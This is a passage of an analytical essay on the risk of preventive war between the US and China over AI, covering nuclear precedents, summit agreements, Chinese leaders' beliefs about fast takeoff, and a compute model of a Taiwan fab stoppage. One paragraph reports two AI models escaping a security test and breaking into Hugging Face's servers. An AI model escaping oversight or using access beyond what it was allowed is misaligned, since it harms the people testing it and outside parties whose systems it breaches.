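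The finding also matters for Taiwan. If Beijing thought an American monopoly would end in an attack on China, it would have more reason to act before the monopoly existed. And if the United States did bomb Chinese data centres, TSMC's factories would be an obvious target for retaliation.

### What happened to nuclear programmes

States have often considered attacking a rival's nuclear programme and have sometimes done it. China's programme in the 1960s is the most useful case, because both superpowers thought about attacking it and neither did.

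President Kennedy was worried enough about a Chinese bomb to look for Soviet help. In July 1963 he told Averell Harriman, who was in Moscow to negotiate a test ban, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. The following year Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, concluded that an attack was not worth the risks. He thought bombing would probably only delay the programme, because American intelligence might not have found every site, and that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power much.

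In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear sites, and China tested its first bomb a month later. But they agreed to look closely at hitting the sites if the United States found itself fighting China for other reasons. That condition bears directly on Taiwan, because an attack they thought too dangerous in peacetime might have become acceptable once a war had started.

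Soviet leaders came closer to a preventive attack, or wanted to appear to. After Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. The US government signalled that it would disapprove. By then China had a small number of nuclear weapons and an enormous army, so the Soviet Union could not expect a quick, easy success. The threat may have been a bluff to get China to negotiate, and border talks began that October.

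| Programme | Possible attacker | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| China, 1963–64 | United States | No attack; China tested a bomb |
| China, 1969 | Soviet Union | No attack; border talks began |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel | Israel bombed a reactor; Iraq started a larger secret programme |
| North Korea, 1994 | United States | No attack; a deal froze plutonium production until 2002 |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel | Israel bombed a reactor; Syria did not retaliate |
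| Iran, 2025 | Israel and United States | Both bombed nuclear sites; another war followed in 2026 |

In these cases, attackers struck only countries that had no nuclear weapons. This supports Burdette and Demelash's argument, since China and the United States both have large nuclear arsenals. The attacks also had mixed results, which should make a government hesitate to start a war to gain a delay.

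The comparison is weaker on the size of the stakes. American officials tolerated a Chinese bomb because they expected it to change little. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to leave it defenceless might take risks that Kennedy and Johnson refused.

### Resilient Equilibrium and AGI Rideout

RAND researchers have proposed two strategies for keeping the risk of preventive war low. Both aim to make a rival's progress tolerable, so that neither country feels it has to attack.

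Mazarr calls his version Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would make this its official doctrine. They could also cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would spend more on intelligence about Chinese AI and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. The most important part is resilience, which means spreading out and protecting data centres, defending power grids and other infrastructure, and preparing the public for disruption. The United States would also keep enough ways to retaliate that no attacker could expect to go unpunished.

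Mazarr is confident largely because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, and to take years to change armies and industries. If so, there will be no single moment when one country gains control of the world, and so no obvious moment to attack. He accepts that leaders might believe otherwise and act on that belief. His strategy is least convincing in a fast takeoff, the case that most people who write about preventive war worry about.

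Its parts also conflict with each other. American investment in AI is supposed to reassure Americans, but to Beijing it would look like a race for dominance. Heavily protected data centres could also alarm Beijing, as the MAIM paper warned.

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy depends less on promises. It draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. To nuclear planners, "riding out" an attack means having enough weapons survive it, such as missiles on submarines, to strike back. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop defences against the new military abilities that AI could give US adversaries. Their priority is to avoid a disaster on the way to AGI, whoever gets there first, and they are not trying to win the race or slow it down.

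If this worked, coming second would be survivable, and the main motive for preventive attack would weaken. But the strategy is written for the United States, which is ahead. In the worked example, China attacks because an American takeoff would cut its chance of winning a war from 0.5 to 0.1. American resilience would not prevent that drop, and China would lose its reason to attack only if its own defences kept its chance at 0.3 or more. A stable balance therefore also requires China to be able to ride out an American takeoff, which few American politicians would want to help it do.

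Building defences against weapons that do not exist yet is also hard, and dispersing American data centres would leave Taiwan's factories as exposed as before.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Washington and Beijing have adopted neither strategy, but they talked about AI at three summits in 2026. After the first, in Beijing in May, Trump said that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails". Asked which guardrails, he answered, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that neither government's official record of the meeting explicitly mentioned their competition over technology. A Chinese commentary, Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S.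 AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), was more positive and credited the summit with helping to make discussion of AI more pragmatic.

The September summit in Washington produced more. Both governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents and speed up work on communications between their armed forces in a crisis, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the name does not mean that the talks are about a takeoff.)

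Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Trump said they had talked about superintelligence with great interest but had not discussed a definition. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders wanted humans always to take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than President Biden's 2024 understanding with Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer. Udinmwen (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026) observed that neither side had explained how the new understanding would work.

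The September agreement is firmer than the November pledge on military AI because both governments announced it. Only the American side has described the November pledge, which an official made public in a television interview, so it is hard to hold China to it. The two leaders also disagree publicly about how far cooperation should go. On the day they met in Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation of AI and Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

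A crisis line could stop an accident from turning into a war. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's network, for example, Washington could quickly explain that it had not ordered an attack. But none of these agreements limits how far or how fast either country can develop AI, and none commits the winner of the race to leave the loser alone. The American rules that cut off most of China's remaining access to TSMC took effect on the same day as the Shenzhen meeting, and Beijing would probably judge American intentions more by those rules than by the word "guardrails".

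### Why Beijing might not believe a promise

The main objection to restraint is, again, the commitment problem. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) look for promises that might overcome it. They define restraint narrowly, as the United States not threatening another country's survival even if American AI made that easy.

They see two obstacles. AI could make the United States so rich and powerful that any penalty it had agreed to in advance would seem trivial. American intentions could also change, because new presidents take office and great power might tempt even a cautious president.

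The model compares a restrained government with an aggressive one that pretends to be restrained. Spending money now to show goodwill does not distinguish them, because the aggressive government would pay the same amount to avoid an attack and then break its word. To distinguish them, a penalty must fall later, apply only to a government that breaks its promise, and be at least as large as the gain from domination. If an aggressive government valued domination at 100, a loss of reputation worth 20 would not stop it. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments might no longer be able to.

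Patell and Guest suggest combining several weaker measures. Congress could demand a say before any first strike and closer oversight of secret weapons programmes that use AI. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their AI should behave. These measures would not bind a determined president, but they would make a sudden attack harder to organise.

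A more radical idea is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. The host could then seize or destroy them if America broke its promise. America might try to take the chips back by force, but it would then have to attack two countries at once. Patell and Guest think Washington is very unlikely to accept anything like this today.

They also consider penalties that take effect automatically. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, if a member complained of a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in 2025, and the sanctions came back. The mechanism worked against a country much weaker than those enforcing it, whereas a promise of restraint would have to bind the strongest country in the world.

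Still, a promise does not have to be perfect to prevent a war. Suppose, again using invented numbers, that Beijing sees a 60% chance that America will gain a decisive advantage, and a 50% chance that America would then use it to destroy the Communist Party's rule. The combined risk is 30%. If Beijing would attack only above 25%, measures that lowered the second figure to 40% would be enough, because the combined risk would fall to 24%. The promise might also need to last only until China caught up. This argument is the best answer to the objection, though it fails if Beijing is sure that America is about to gain the advantage and intends to use it against the Party.

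### Whether inspections could replace trust

Supporters of restraint also answer that China need not rely on American promises if it can check what America is doing. Patell and Guest say China would have to confirm that the AI systems it knows about cannot or will not help to destroy another country, and that no others exist. Checking for hidden systems might mean tracking large amounts of computing power inside the United States. Taiwan's dominance in chipmaking could help, since TSMC's records would show how many chips existed.

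Checking what a known system can do is much harder. Developers still cannot make AI reliably refuse forbidden requests, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply remove its safeguards. An AI that would never design a weapon might still make scientific discoveries that lead to one, or help build a successor without the same limits. *The Manhattan Trap* also discusses a trade-off in allowing inspections, since inspectors could steal what they see.

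Even good inspections don't settle how to respond to a state that cheats. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a detailed draft treaty, would allow members to take "Protective Actions" against a state that tried to build one. These could include narrowly targeted airstrikes if diplomacy had failed, with a review afterwards to prevent abuse. The draft keeps preventive attack as a last resort, but under rules that countries would have accepted beforehand. That is probably safer than leaving each government to decide alone, but enforcing the rules against a nuclear power would be very dangerous.

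Patell and Guest also discuss building limits into the chips themselves, so that the hardware would enforce an agreement and rivals could check it. The engineers who proposed these limits think they might take several years to develop, and data centres would still be full of older chips without them.

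## Do Chinese leaders expect a fast takeoff?

A preventive attack on Taiwan's chip factories would make sense to Beijing only if its leaders believed that an American takeoff was coming. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the researcher Sihao Huang imagined a Chinese decision-maker concluding that AI was "going to forever make America dominant in human history". Xi has not expressed this fear in public, but he would have little reason to, since doing so would draw attention to China's weakness and might encourage the Americans to go faster.

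The evidence is therefore indirect, and some of it is much more informative than the rest. Xi's speeches and the national plans are the best public guide to what the leadership has agreed on. A minister's signed essay carries less weight, and an article in a Party journal may show only what its editors consider acceptable. Scientists and company heads speak mostly for themselves, though *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that their ideas help shape policy. Spending often reveals more than any of these, because a government that expected a takeoff within a few years would want to prepare for it.

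### Xi's speeches and the national plans

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi called AI a new engine of economic growth and compared it to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, according to the state broadcaster's website (央视网, *面对AI时代之问 习近平以三喻作答*, 2026). He also called for systems to monitor AI risks and respond to emergencies, and wanted to "ensure that artificial intelligence always remains under human control", as translated in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*.

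Xi has evidently considered that AI might escape human control. But the measures he proposed, such as laws and early-warning systems, suit a technology that develops over years. The passages of his speech that state media have since repeated do not mention AI improving itself. Xi also said in the speech that AI should be a symphony and not one country's solo. This could be a complaint about American dominance, but it accompanied an offer to train 5,000 people from developing countries.

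Xi had been more specific in April 2025, when he told the Politburo, the Party's top policymaking body, that China's AI development should focus on applications. The national plans fit that instruction. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI+" plan of August 2025 aims for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and the Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 continues AI+. A government that expected superintelligence before 2030 would be unlikely to set these targets.

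In April 2023, the Politburo told officials to take the development of AGI seriously. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, such as an ordinary chatbot, which weakens this as evidence that Chinese leaders expect a fast takeoff.

### The Minister of State Security's essay

Chen Yixin, who runs China's main civilian intelligence agency, published an essay on AI and national security on 13 September 2026, after a week of warnings from Silicon Valley that AI could destroy humanity. His first concern was that deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" could damage social stability, and his second was cyberthreats. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (Thorbecke, 2026) notes that the essay does not mention human extinction. *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact* (The News International, 2026) presents the essay as a warning about the Party's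 hold on power. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026) similarly argues that China's AI race is inseparable from the need to preserve Party control.

Chen's job is to protect Party rule, so the essay's emphasis is unsurprising. His ministry would be among the first to tell Xi if an American laboratory seemed close to a takeoff, but it would be very unlikely to publish that conclusion. Although the essay is good evidence of what worries the security services day to day, it is poor evidence of their secret assessments.

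### The Qiushi article

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with what people expect of it, and could threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

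Whether it signals a change of policy is less clear. Some may read it as the journal's own view, and it does not call for AI development to slow down. The Chinese phrase, 智能爆发, is also ambiguous. Some Chinese readers take it in the looser sense of "intelligence burst", which need not involve AI improving itself.

The article also had some precedent. In January the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, had published a conversation about superintelligence between one of its commentators and Zeng Yi, a prominent AI safety researcher. In July Zeng told a forum in Beijing that there had always been a risk of AI replacing people and causing their extinction (观察者网, *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在*, 2026).

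Later that month *Qiushi*'s website carried a commentary by Zhong Yan about two OpenAI models that had escaped from a security test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Zhong wrote that more and more people saw loss of control as a real risk rather than science fiction, but insisted that refusing to develop AI was never the answer. Zhong also blamed the incident on America's market-led approach.

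Two weeks after the November article, the same website reposted a *People's Daily* essay by Zhang Hongshi, the head of a provincial academy of social sciences. Zhang listed loss of control as one of many risks, along with deepfakes and the misuse of data, and recommended safety tests, record-keeping and clearer legal responsibility. The essay showed no sign of a new Party line on the intelligence explosion.

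*Qiushi*'s editors would not have printed the warning if they thought the leadership would object, so it shows that the idea is now respectable. It does not show that Xi shares it. Suppose an observer had thought it 15% likely that China's leaders took a fast takeoff seriously, and that such an article was twice as likely to appear if they did. The observer should then raise the estimate to about 26%. (Both starting numbers are invented.)

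The danger in the article is also a weaker reason for a preventive attack on Taiwan. An AI that threatened human survival would be as dangerous in a Chinese laboratory as in an American one, so a leader who feared it might want to stop an American project but would have an equally good reason to limit China's own and seek an agreement. The argument for an attack depends more on the fear that America would keep control of its AI and use it to dominate China.

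### Chinese laboratories on self-improvement

Company heads talk about recursive self-improvement much more freely than officials do. In March 2026 Luo Fuli, who leads AI model development at the electronics company Xiaomi, predicted that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the following year and said that developers had begun to see a practical way to achieve it. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that policymakers and investors packed the room. Zhipu, another leading developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", as jacquesthibs reports.

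Executives who need investors have reason to sound ambitious, and a model that helps train its successor may not lead to an intelligence explosion. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are becoming convinced that AGI is coming but do not yet believe in superintelligence. A company can expect AI to match its engineers within a few years and still assume that rivals will catch up a few months later, as they have until now.

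Clark describes AscendGYM, software for testing how well AI models write efficient code for Huawei's Ascend chips, and calls such tools an ingredient of AI self-improvement in China. The two best models in the tests were American: Anthropic's Opus 5 came first and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 second. The Chinese model GLM-5.3, made by Zhipu, came third.

ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* accepts that the United States leads in automating AI research, but points out that not all Chinese work aims at quick economic returns. Chinese researchers also have their own theories of how intelligence works and what it would take to build it.

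China's leaders have at least heard the case for AGI from people who believe in it. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has long described AGI as the company's goal. He attended meetings with Premier Li Qiang in January 2025 and with Xi a month later.

### Where the money and chips go

There is no public sign that Beijing has gathered its chips and researchers into one national AGI project. China's best models come from competing companies, several of which give their models away. In a September 2026 essay on a Shanghai news site, Zhou Li lists three recent Chinese models whose weights anyone can download: Moonshot's Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion parameters), DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, presents Kimi K3 as a Chinese contribution to the world. A government that expected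 the best model to determine who ruled the world would probably not let its companies publish their models' weights.

State funding also suggests that Chinese leaders don't expect a fast takeoff, since the larger of two recent funds supports the chip industry, which will need years to catch up. The central government and state banks set up that fund in 2024 with 344 billion yuan ($47 billion). A national AI fund followed in 2025 with about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion).

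The Party's writers defend these priorities. In a June 2026 issue of *Hongqi Wengao*, a magazine published by *Qiushi*, Yang Jianlei describes AI as a tool of production and warns that myths about it, such as panic over machines replacing people, could lead to strategic misjudgement. Yang admits that China still depends on other countries for its best training chips, but he thinks its factories, data and electricity let it develop AI through use in industry, without piling up computing power as the West does. Zhou adds that many in the industry now see electricity, more than chips, as the main limit on growth. Leaders who believed these arguments would expect China's position to improve over time.

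Beijing's treatment of Nvidia may be the best evidence that Chinese leaders don't expect a fast takeoff. As described earlier, Beijing has discouraged Chinese companies from buying foreign AI chips, even those Washington would let them buy. This policy makes sense if the race will last ten or twenty years and China needs its own chip industry, but if a takeoff were two years away, China would want every chip it could get. Someone in Beijing may have argued for buying more, but the policy suggests that the leadership is planning for a long competition.

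### Whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this to shortages in the industry and Beijing's own priorities, which it says have pushed Chinese developers to compete in other ways. Some Chinese scholars doubt that the American race is worth running at all. Jiang Yuhao argues that enormous spending on AI has raised productivity very little outside the technology sector, according to a summary of his article in *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

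This reading fits China's spending and plans, but a shortage of computing power could also explain them. A country with a fifth of its rival's computing power might concentrate on applications because it does not believe in superintelligence, or because it does but cannot win the race to build it. Its spending would look much the same in either case for a while, but a government that believed it could not win would be far more likely to consider sabotage or war. China has discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips, which suggests that it is closer to not believing in superintelligence, since a government desperate for computing power would not turn it away.

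The other reading is that China is beginning to take a fast takeoff seriously. Its supporters can point to Xi's remarks about human control, the *Qiushi* article and the laboratories' new discussion of AI self-improvement, all from 2026. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *The Free World Must Prevail* that once the Party "wakes up to AGI" it would have a clear path to becoming competitive. So far the shift has been gradual, and has produced more writing about safety than about racing to AGI.

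The two readings are compatible, because the first is mostly about what China does and the second is about what people there have started to say. Ideas can circulate for years before a government spends money on them. The best guess is that Xi regards AI as extremely important and potentially dangerous, but does not expect an American takeoff within the next few years. That guess deserves moderate confidence at most, because few people make the decisions and they reveal little.

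### What Beijing could learn about a secret takeoff

Chinese leaders could change their beliefs quickly if they learned that a takeoff had started. They can currently learn a good deal from public sources. Zhong's commentary on the Hugging Face break-in relied on OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay on 6 September warning that no laboratory had worked out how to monitor and control advanced AI systems, and a Chinese news site ran a long article about it within four days (观察者网, *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报*, 2026).

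A lab that wanted to hide a takeoff would stop publishing such things, so Beijing would have to use other sources. The delays below are rough guesses.

| Source | What it could show | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Company statements | Claims that AI is doing the research | Days, until the company goes quiet |
| Spies and hacked files | Unreleased models and the pace of research | Weeks to months |
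| Chip orders and power use | Growth in computing power | Months, and little sign of a software takeoff |
| Released products | Proof of new abilities | Until the company chooses to release them |

Spying matters most in this case. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report that calls for much tighter security, describes all the leading American laboratories as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated". If so, Beijing might learn of a takeoff within weeks. But outsiders cannot check the claim, and a spy who can copy files may not know which ones matter.

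A halt in publication can also reveal secret work. In April 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and guessed correctly that the work had become secret. Soviet spies had already obtained a British report that a bomb was feasible. Stalin still approved only a small project, and didn't make the bomb a top priority until August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima.

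Stalin had information about the American atomic bomb project for years before he acted on it fully, partly because he was fighting for survival against Germany and partly because he distrusted his spies and scientists. Chinese leaders might also want proof before risking a war. Suppose a takeoff lasted nine months, Chinese intelligence needed three to become confident, and the leadership argued for another two. Four months would remain, and an invasion fleet would need much of that time to prepare. A missile attack on Taiwan's fabs could come sooner, but by then the American laboratory would have most of the chips it needed. If Chinese leaders wait for proof, the most likely result of a secret takeoff is that they find out too late to stop it by attacking Taiwan.

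### Signs of a change of belief

The clearest sign that Chinese leaders expected a fast takeoff would be a reversal of their policy on chips. If Beijing suddenly encouraged companies to buy all the American chips they could, and gathered the chips in a few state-controlled data centres, it would probably have decided that the next two or three years mattered more than self-reliance. Merging the leading AI laboratories would be another sign.

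A ban on open models would be a more ambiguous sign, because it might reflect fear of a takeoff but could equally be meant to protect trade secrets or keep hacking tools in China. According to ChinaTalk, Reuters reported in July 2026 that regulators were considering limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models. DeepSeek still published V4 Pro's weights in August.

A statement by Xi or the Politburo that AI could soon improve itself, or that an American lead would threaten China's security permanently, would be a sign that Chinese leaders expect a fast takeoff. Chinese negotiators, who have so far discussed guardrails and communication with Washington, might also start asking for limits on automated AI research. Such a request would show that they took a takeoff seriously and still hoped to prevent one without a war.

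Chinese officials' use of the word "superintelligence" is weak evidence that they expect a fast takeoff, because Washington now uses the word for all AI. *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry responded in September that it "respects the U.S. formulation". A Chinese diplomat who uses the term may therefore only be adopting the U.S. wording out of politeness.

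## Who would lose more computing power if Taiwan's factories stopped?

Attacking Taiwan to slow American AI makes sense only if the United States would lose much more computing power than China. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) claim in *Superintelligence Strategy* that it would, because Western countries depend on Taiwan for high-end AI chips, while China spends as much on its own chip industry every year as the United States committed in the whole CHIPS Act, its 2022 law subsidising chip factories. They argue that an invasion could therefore reverse the West's advantage in AI chips and give China a decisive lead in AI.

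Figures from 2026 suggest that the United States would lose more computing power than China. But the United States already has far more chips installed, so the figures don't show that China would take the lead in the first several years.

### What each country has now

Researchers measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's stock at 17.1 million, up 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That figure is probably for the end of 2025, since Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the stock at around 20 million in May.

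If the stock grew 3.3-fold to 17.1 million H100-equivalents during 2025, companies added about 12 million that year. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the compute sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. This suggests that companies added about 30 million in 2026, for a rough total of 47 million at the end of the year. Nvidia's output is consistent with this estimate. It is making about 6 million AI chips this year, which would equal 21 million H100-equivalents if each were as powerful as its B300. Google's chips added another 2 million in the third quarter alone.

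Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that, since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Out of 47 million H100-equivalents, that is about 34 million for the United States and 4.7 million for China. Adding up China's known sources of chips gives a slightly lower total of about 4 million, which the model below uses.

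The resulting ratio of 8.5 to 1 lies between two recent estimates. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts American compute at roughly seven times China's, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, at nine times. The five-to-one ratios mentioned earlier were for 2024 and 2025. Some figures also make China look stronger because they measure compute by electricity use, and Chinese chips do less work per watt. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, for example, gives China about 11% of world AI compute measured in gigawatts.

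The United States depends almost entirely on Taiwan, because as of June TSMC still sent even its Arizona wafers there for packaging. If the United States keeps adding 22 million H100-equivalents a year (72% of 30 million), it could perhaps still add 1 million a year without Taiwan. This guess allows for some packaging elsewhere and a few chips from Intel and Samsung.

### Where China gets its chips

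Huawei is China's most important supplier of AI chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that it will make 1.5 million of them this year. Its flagship, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing power of an H100 and a seventh that of a B300. Even if all 1.5 million chips were Ascend 950s, they would equal only about 750,000 H100s, roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's total.

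SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC without the best lithography machines. Somala and Bye do not expect Chinese versions of those machines until after 2030. Huawei plans to make its chips bigger and to connect 8,192 of them in one system. It will also stack processors on top of each other, but not in its AI chips until 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to do the same in 2028. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind.

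Memory also constrains Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output could fall from just under 4% of Nvidia's to around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Huawei would not necessarily make less than it does today, because 1% of Nvidia's output in 2028 would be about 1.3 million H100-equivalents if Nvidia's output grows 2.5-fold a year.

Cambricon, Hygon and Alibaba's chip company T-Head also make AI chips. Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese chips now account for more than half of the country's market. If Chinese companies make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year and China imports about as many, it gains about 2 million a year. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect the domestic share to rise much further. China would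 then lose less if Taiwan's factories stopped, but because its market is small, even a large domestic share would not amount to many chips.

Washington has licensed some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, and smugglers have brought in many other chips. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute at the time. One smuggling route appears to run through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

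Chinese companies also rent chips in foreign data centres, which none of these figures include. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, describes a Singapore company, Megaspeed, that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025 and may have owners with ties to China. Assuming a price of $30,000 per H100-equivalent, that would buy about 150,000 H100-equivalents. Chinese companies could be renting much more than this in total. About 18% of the world's AI compute, or 8.5 million H100-equivalents, is outside both America and China, and renting a tenth of it would increase China's compute by a fifth. American rules have required licences for much of this business since November, and in a war China would probably lose the rest at once.

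China's data centres are correspondingly small. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in the country, with up to 286 megawatts for AI. Yet *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that it has about 7% of the compute of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### A simple model

A country's compute after *t* years is what it has now plus *t* times what it adds each year. If Taiwan's factories stop, only additions from elsewhere count. The inputs, in millions of H100-equivalents, are:

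| | America | China |
|---|---|---|
| Installed now | 34 | 4 |
| Yearly additions | 22 | 2 |
| Yearly additions without Taiwan | 1 | 1 |

China's chip imports stop in this model because Taiwan makes Nvidia's chips too. Smugglers could still move chips that already exist, but that supply would soon run down.

| Years from now | America and China, factories running | Ratio | America and China, factories stopped | Ratio |
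|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 and 6 | 9.3 | 35 and 5 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 78 and 8 | 9.8 | 36 and 6 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 122 and 12 | 10.2 | 38 and 8 | 4.8 |

After four years without Taiwan's factories, America would have 69% less compute than if they had kept running, and China would have 33% less. Hendrycks and colleagues are therefore right that America would lose more, both in total and as a proportion. But America would still have nearly five times as much compute as China. To catch up in four years, China would have to add 8.5 million H100-equivalents a year, more than eight times what it makes now.

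The model probably understates America's loss, because it holds yearly additions at their 2026 level. If they kept growing 2.5-fold a year, America would add 55 million next year and end it with 89 million, compared with 35 million if Taiwan's factories stopped. Growth that fast cannot last long, and You expects that further scaling would eventually require an economic transformation. The true loss is probably between the two versions. America's position after a stoppage is the same in both, because it depends on the chips it already has.

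### China's output in a war

The least certain input is how many chips China could make after a war started. Its factories depend on foreign machines that need spare parts and servicing, and Huawei has relied on foreign memory. AI Futures Project pointed out in 2025 that Huawei's best chips at the time also used processors from TSMC. Sanctions might therefore cut Chinese production well below 1 million chips a year. But the government could give AI chips priority over phones and everything else SMIC makes.

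| China's yearly output without Taiwan | Ratio after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 million | 8.1 | 7.8 | 7.3 |
| 1 million | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| 3 million | 5.0 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 1 million at first, doubling every year | 7.0 | 5.1 | 2.0 |

America stays ahead in every row. China would overtake it if Chinese output doubled every year for much longer than four years and American companies had not found other suppliers by then. This scenario is the strongest argument that an invasion would reverse the balance, but it requires both very fast Chinese expansion under wartime sanctions and a very slow American recovery.

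America's own output matters less at first. Its lead after four years would be 4.8 to 1 if it got 1 million a year from outside Taiwan, and 5.8 to 1 if it got 3 million.

The more serious objection, raised earlier, is that a pooled Chinese project would compete with single American companies, not with America's total. AI Futures Project estimated in 2025 that Google, probably the American company with the most compute, had about 15% of the world's total. On current figures, that share would be about 7 million H100-equivalents. If China put all its chips into one project, the project would have 4 million now and 8 million after four years without Taiwan. That would be slightly more than Google would have if it got no new chips.

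However, the United States could pool its chips too, and a war over Taiwan would give it a strong reason to. American laboratories could also get more computing power without new chips. As the title of You's essay suggests, they do not use most of the world's AI compute. American cloud companies own much of the rest and could rent it to them.

Outside AI, China has more to lose. Epoch AI traced chips through each country's industries to model a shock from Taiwan and a wider break in trade, and found China 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States. A Chinese leader who cared only about the AI race might accept that damage, but one who also cared about exports and jobs would see it as a self-inflicted recession.

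### Why the date of the attack matters

Stopping Taiwan's factories would end the supply of new chips, but American data centres would keep the 34 million H100-equivalents they already have. That number would keep growing at first, because companies would still be installing chips that had left Taiwan before the attack.

If a takeoff needs only better software, those chips might be enough. AI Futures Project modelled an AI company that suddenly gains a thousand times as much research talent, all at the level of the best human researchers, but no more chips. Progress speeds up only 25-fold because the researchers have to share the chips for their experiments, but the company would still make a year's progress in about two weeks. An attack on Taiwan after the speedup had started would do little to stop it.

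An attack two years before a takeoff would do much more damage than one a year before. In the simple model, stopping the factories one year before would leave America with 63% of the compute it would otherwise have had when the takeoff began, and stopping them two years before would leave it with 46%. If the compute America adds each year were still growing 2.5-fold annually, the figures would be 39% and 16%.

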